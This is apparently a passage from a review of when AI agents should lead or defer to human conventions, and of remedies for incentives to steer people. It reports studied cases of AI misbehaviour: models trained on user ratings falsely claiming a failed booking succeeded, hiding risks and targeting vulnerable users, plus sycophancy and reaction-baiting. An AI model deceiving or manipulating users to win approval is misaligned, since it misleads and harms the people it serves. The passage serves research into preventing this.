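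*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) suggests that the stakes matter too, because in its simulations sharing the person's values was important for trust when the task was risky. A designer who wants a robot to keep people's trust may also have to reward it for doing so. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) describes earlier simulations in which a robot could "manipulate" trust unless its reward included a term for gaining it.

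These results are consistent with those from the table study. The robot carrying the table had information about its own sensor that the person lacked, which gave it a reason to lead. The search system also had better information than the soldier about where threats were likely, but it had no comparable claim to decide how to weigh injury against time. People put the most trust in the version that led on where threats were likely and followed the soldier on how to make that tradeoff.

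### Three designs from 2026

Nikolaidis and colleagues' robots need a designer to list the possible plans and rate each one. Three designs from 2026 train an agent to learn when to lead. Two of them, *ConventionPlay* and Biswas and colleagues' NestRL, train the agent with partners that can adapt. Sheng and Paleja designed the third, Influence-Based Team Steering, for teams that may include more than one person (*Beyond Partner Diversity*, 2026).

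| Design | Training partners | How the agent learns to lead | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ConventionPlay* | Some follow one convention, others can follow several | It tries better conventions before settling | No |
| NestRL (Biswas and colleagues) | Partners that wait to see what the agent does | It commits first, or tests what its partner can do | Yes, 25 people |
| Influence-Based Team Steering (Sheng and Paleja) | Fixed teams with different ways of working | It earns a bonus for moving play toward those of stronger teams | Yes, 30 people |

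*ConventionPlay* first groups self-play agents by which partners they work well with, and treats each group as a convention. It then trains followers that can each adapt to only some of these conventions. The final agent trains with both the original agents and the followers, without being told which kind it is paired with. In a 20-round matrix game with a partner that always followed the least valuable convention, the final agent tried other options for three to six rounds before adopting the partner's convention, while most rival agents adopted it after one to three.

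This extra testing helps only if the partner can change. *ConventionPlay* reports that when some conventions are more valuable than others, the agent paired with adaptive partners scores 10–50% more than its rivals, but with fixed partners it scores up to 5% less. The loss was larger in one version of a manufacturing task, where the agent scored 74 with fixed partners and the best rival scored 81.

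In another version of that task, with adaptive partners, it scored 54 and the best rival scored 14. The rivals and their partners had each learned to wait for the other to commit, so both kept putting off a decision. Someone may therefore have to lead even if nobody minds which convention the team adopts.

NestRL's main achievement is breaking this deadlock in a task where all the salads are equally good. With adaptive partners, its agent committed first in about 80% of attempts, compared with 23–46% for agents trained by standard methods. Its success rate was similar whether it committed before its partner (89%) or after (83%), which suggests that who commits first matters less than whether anyone does. In the human study, participants felt less rushed with the NestRL agent than with its rival and rated it as more adaptive (4.4 compared with 2.6 on a seven-point scale), although it had been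 trained to take the initiative. People may call a partner adaptive because the work goes smoothly, regardless of who adapted.

Sheng and Paleja's method first trains a varied set of teams. During this stage, an agent earns a bonus when its action makes a teammate more likely to do something useful in the next few steps. Rewarding a specific form of cooperation would be simpler but can make teams perform worse. In one kitchen with three cooks, a bonus for handing over items lowered the average score from 105 to 48, and some agents passed items back and forth without making progress. With the bonus for influencing teammates, the average was 156.

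A second network then learns to recognise which team a stretch of play resembles. If p(m) is the probability that it resembles team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

Q = Σ p(m) S(m).

The final agent earns a bonus during training whenever Q rises. Suppose there are two teams, with scores of 0.4 and 0.9, and the probability that play resembles the better one rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Q then rises from 0.55 to 0.70, so the agent earns a bonus proportional to the 0.15 increase. To keep training stable, Sheng and Paleja don't penalize the agent when Q falls. In principle, an agent could earn the bonus repeatedly by letting play get worse and then improving it, although it would usually lose points for the soups it failed to serve.

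In the human study, 10 people each played alone with an agent, and another 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. Everyone played in three kitchens with the new agent, an MEP agent and a GAMMA agent, and the human players could not talk.

| Setting | Influence-Based Team Steering | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, Pipeline kitchen | 251 | 217 | 174 |
| Two people, Forced Coordination kitchen | 479 | 435 | 423 |

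The new agent's lead was significant in both settings, but Sheng and Paleja report no other significant differences in their 12 comparisons. In the games with two people, participants trusted their human teammate more than any agent. The study measured scores and ratings, not whether people changed how they played, so it doesn't show that the agent's higher scores came from steering them.

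## Removing the incentive to steer, and the costs of deference

Sheng and Paleja rewarded their agents for influencing teammates, but an agent can learn to steer people without such a reward. This can happen if its reward depends on what people do later and its training includes people who respond to it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high reward, whether the agent earned it by doing the task well or by making its partners easier to work with.

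### How steering arises by accident

A system that recommends news articles might earn reward for correctly predicting what a user will click. It can earn more by making better predictions or by making users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the predicted crash.

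One precaution is to train the algorithm on immediate reward only, so that it gains nothing by changing people to get more reward later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent 0.5 points now but gains it 1 point in the next round, so cooperation represents any action that gives up immediate reward to improve the agent's later situation. An agent that maximizes only immediate reward should never cooperate, and agents trained by a standard method almost never did.

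Adding population-based training, in which copies of the best learners replace the worst, changed the result. Large populations often learned to cooperate, partly because learners that had just cooperated had higher scores at the time of selection. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, failed by learning to cooperate in three of five runs, even without selection. An agent that tends to repeat its moves usually cooperates just after it has cooperated, when its score is high, so the algorithm overestimates the value of cooperating.

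In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner and changed users' interests more. The simulation assumed that seeing articles on a topic increases interest in it, so it shows that training can exploit this effect, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in real readers.

Language models can learn to manipulate the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model's attempt to book a ticket failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel. In another task, it learned to leave out the risks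 of harmful actions, because users who took those actions gave better ratings later in the conversation.

The model could also single out vulnerable users. When only 2% of simulated users gave it good ratings for encouraging their harmful habits, it learned to encourage those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training, so a designer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

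There is also evidence from real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and encouraged impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' ratings, which probably contributed to this behavior. Early tests had looked good because the people who tried the model liked it.

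*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder problem at Meta, which trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more of them. But too much of this training made the chatbot end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which invited the reaction without making the answer more useful.

Competition for approval can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misleading or otherwise harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, often from a low level. In the largest relative increase, the share of one model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, though the other model's share fell.

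One test can't show that a model has no tendency to manipulate people. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated others in six environments. The ranking in one environment barely predicted the ranking in another, with an average correlation of 0.055. Testers also need to measure whether manipulation works, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and decisions.

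### Which path each remedy cuts

An agent's action can affect its reward along three paths:

- action → state of the task → reward
- action → person's immediate reaction → reward
- action → person's habits and preferences → person's later behaviour → later reward

An agent has an incentive to change people's habits only if its actions can affect those habits and the habits can affect its reward. Designers can remove the incentive by breaking either link.

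| Remedy | Effect on the path through habits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed human model | Cuts the link from action to habits during training | Exploiting people's existing reactions |
| Short horizon | Cuts the link from later behaviour to reward | Influence that pays off immediately |
| Path-specific objective | Cuts the link from action to habits when calculating reward | Changes in habits as a side effect |
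| Penalty for changing preferences | Leaves the path in place but makes using it expensive | Influence that gains more than the penalty |

If an agent trains with a model that imitates people but doesn't learn, it has no reason to change people's habits, though it still has a reason to exploit them. The fixed model also becomes outdated. If designers then test several agents with real people for a month and keep the one that scores highest, they may select the agent that changed people most, just as population-based training selected the learners that cooperated.

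An agent with a short horizon, which ignores all later rewards, may plan badly. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds to each action's reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its actual results. A plan to change people over many steps then earns reward only if the overseer expects each step to be useful. But the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise, which could include a better convention.

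The method can't prevent manipulation that takes a single step, such as flattery, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two steps. A short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does later. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks at first but eventually loses readers' trust. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This could discourage flattery, but it also restores the reward for changing what satisfies people.

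**Path-specific objectives.** Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving out any reward that the agent gains by changing the person. The steering problem, choosing A to maximise J(A, R(A)), in effect becomes:

choose A to maximise J(A, R(D)),

where D is a default policy for the agent and R(D) is how the person would respond to it. The agent still plans for changes in the person that would happen under D, but gets no credit for those it causes by departing from D. Training against a fixed human model is the special case in which the person is assumed to stay the same.

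In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the short path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path, because the objective only removes the incentive to push and gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

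The calculation requires knowing what people would have done under the default policy. Experiments alone can't establish this over more than one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to decide which parts of a person the agent should not try to control. For example, if a recommender may build users' loyalty but not change their tastes, designers have to define the difference between loyalty and taste.

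**Penalties for changing preferences.** In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) score a recommender against three sets of preferences: those that users develop with it, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of the three scores.

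| Recommender | Preferences users developed | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender with a long horizon and no penalty looks best when judged only by the preferences it helped create. The items users chose from its recommendations were worth nothing by the preferences those users started with.

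The researchers simulated all the users and designed the test so that changing the users' preferences would increase engagement. In practice, a designer has to estimate users' preferences from their choices. When Carroll, Dragan and colleagues did this, the penalised recommender still did much better than an unpenalised one, but the estimates put the unpenalised one's total score at 7.17 when it was actually 3.36.

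Penalizing an agent whenever people depart from their original preferences gives it a reason to stop them from changing their minds. A path-specific objective has the advantage of not rewarding the agent for keeping people as they are.

### Influence that remains, and drifting conventions

People learn from any partner, even one with no incentive to teach them, as they did from self-play agents in Overcooked. Similarly, in a simulated news service, Farquhar and colleagues found that an objective that removed the incentive to steer users slowed changes in their preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop those changes. Even random recommendations caused some change, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

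Retraining can turn such side effects into steady drift, even when no version of the agent gains anything in training from changing people. Suppose drivers leave a gap of 2 seconds to the car in front. A self-driving car trained on their behaviour leaves 1.8 seconds, because its reward also favours speed. Drivers who share the road with many of these cars close a quarter of the difference, so they now leave 1.95 seconds. If the designers record traffic again and retrain the car, it leaves 1.75 seconds, and drivers shorten their gap to 1.9 seconds. Each cycle shortens drivers' gap by 0.05 seconds, so after ten cycles it is 1.5 seconds.

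If the designers had kept the original recordings, the car would have stayed at 1.8 seconds and people's gap would have levelled off there. But the car would have missed any changes people made for their own reasons. A one-session experiment can't measure this kind of drift, so designers would need to track people's behaviour over months and ideally compare it with that of a similar group that rarely meets the agent.

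### The case for deference

Someone who changes a convention that other people live by makes a decision for them, even if the new convention is better. This argument is weakened by the fact that most people inherited their conventions rather than choosing them. Still, people can notice and discuss a change that someone else proposes, while they may not notice thousands of machines gradually changing how they drive. The objection that steering violates people's autonomy is therefore stronger against hidden steering than against an honest explanation that people can reject.

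Deference also makes agents predictable. Someone who meets robots from three companies has nothing new to learn if all three follow local custom, but may have to learn three conventions if each robot uses its own.

An agent may also be wrong about which convention is better. Suppose following people's convention earns 6 points, while leading them to another earns 10 if the agent is right that it's better and nothing if it's wrong. Even if people switch immediately, leading is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 60% likely to be right. When many agents run the same software, they repeat the same mistake everywhere. An agent that defers can still make errors, such as driving on the wrong side of the road because it misidentified the local convention.

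Finally, people who switch to suit an agent may no longer coordinate with one another. Suppose again that the old convention earns 6 points, the new one earns 10 and a mismatch earns nothing, and that a person who can keep only one habit meets agents in 20% of encounters. If the agents follow the old convention, the person averages 6 points. If the agents insist on the new one, the person averages 4.8 by keeping the old habit and 2 by switching alone. Everyone would average 10 if they all switched together, but no one gains by switching first.

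The calculation changes if agents are more common. If a share s of encounters is with agents that insist, each person does better to switch, even if nobody else has, when 10s > 6(1 − s), or when s is above 37.5%. Above that share, the agents' designer has chosen the convention for the whole group, perhaps without meaning to.

### The case against deference

In the same example, if agents always defer to the old convention, the group keeps earning 6 points when it could earn 10. In experiments, people have sometimes done better when an agent led. Instead of always deferring, an agent can suggest a switch and help everyone make it at the same time. This avoids most of the mismatches and leaves the decision to the group, but it requires a way to ask everyone.

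Conventions can also be unfair. Suppose one convention at a junction gives drivers on the main road 8 points and those on the side road 2, while another gives each group 4. An agent that maximises total points will choose the first, and an agent that follows custom will keep to the first if it is already in place. A common-payoff game can't represent this unfairness because all players receive the same reward.

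A partial answer is that an agent can follow a convention without taking every advantage it offers. A self-driving car can let a side-road driver go first, or slow down for a pedestrian who would otherwise have stepped back. It gives up its priority without forcing other drivers to give up theirs. If many cars do this, however, people may come to expect it, which can change the convention.

An agent that defers to human conventions can adapt to each group separately, but it has no clear rule to follow when people whose conventions differ are present together. Following the majority would make the agent useful to more people, but the minority would have to do all the adapting.

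Deference can also make a convention harder to change. An agent trained on past behaviour keeps rewarding people who follow the old convention and doesn't cooperate with those who try a new one. Updating its training data helps only if people manage to change their behaviour anyway.

### Which preferences count?

If an agent changes what people want, it isn't clear whose judgement should decide whether the change was good. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. They compare eight ways for an agent to decide which preferences to serve.

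| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores objections the person had before the agent changed them |
| Initial | Those the person started with | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the agent | Doesn't let the agent help people improve on that |
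| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Often leaves the agent with little it can do |
| Myopic | Those at the current step only | Still allows influence in one step |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All the sets of preferences the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

In one example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy recommendation at −100, but once it has changed him, he rates each further one at 100. Under the real-time objective, the recommender gains by changing him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The initial objective protects Bob if he starts without conspiracy beliefs. If he already has them, it rewards the recommender for maintaining them, and retraining may not help, because he will again ask for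 conspiracy content.

ParetoUD allows an agent to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing without the agent, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be made better by the standard of some of those preferences without becoming worse by the standard of others. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that designers can't avoid deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable, but note that people often help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory.

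Conventions are sometimes an easier case, because people can change what they do without changing what they want. Drivers who switch from the left side of the road to the right still want to get home safely. If the new convention is safer and switching does little harm, they have no reason to judge the result differently before and after the switch.

People's approval after a switch is weak evidence that the switch was a good idea. By Lewis's definition, people who follow a convention want everyone else to follow it, so they would probably defend whichever one they ended up with. A designer learns more by asking people before the switch, while they can still compare the two conventions and refuse the change.

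Even a strict rule against unwanted influence can't settle a conflict between groups. If one group passes on the left and another on the right, any change that suits one may make the other worse off, so a test like ParetoUD might allow only inaction. A robot that meets both groups in a corridor can stop, but then it blocks everyone. If it moves, it has to follow one group's convention over the other's.
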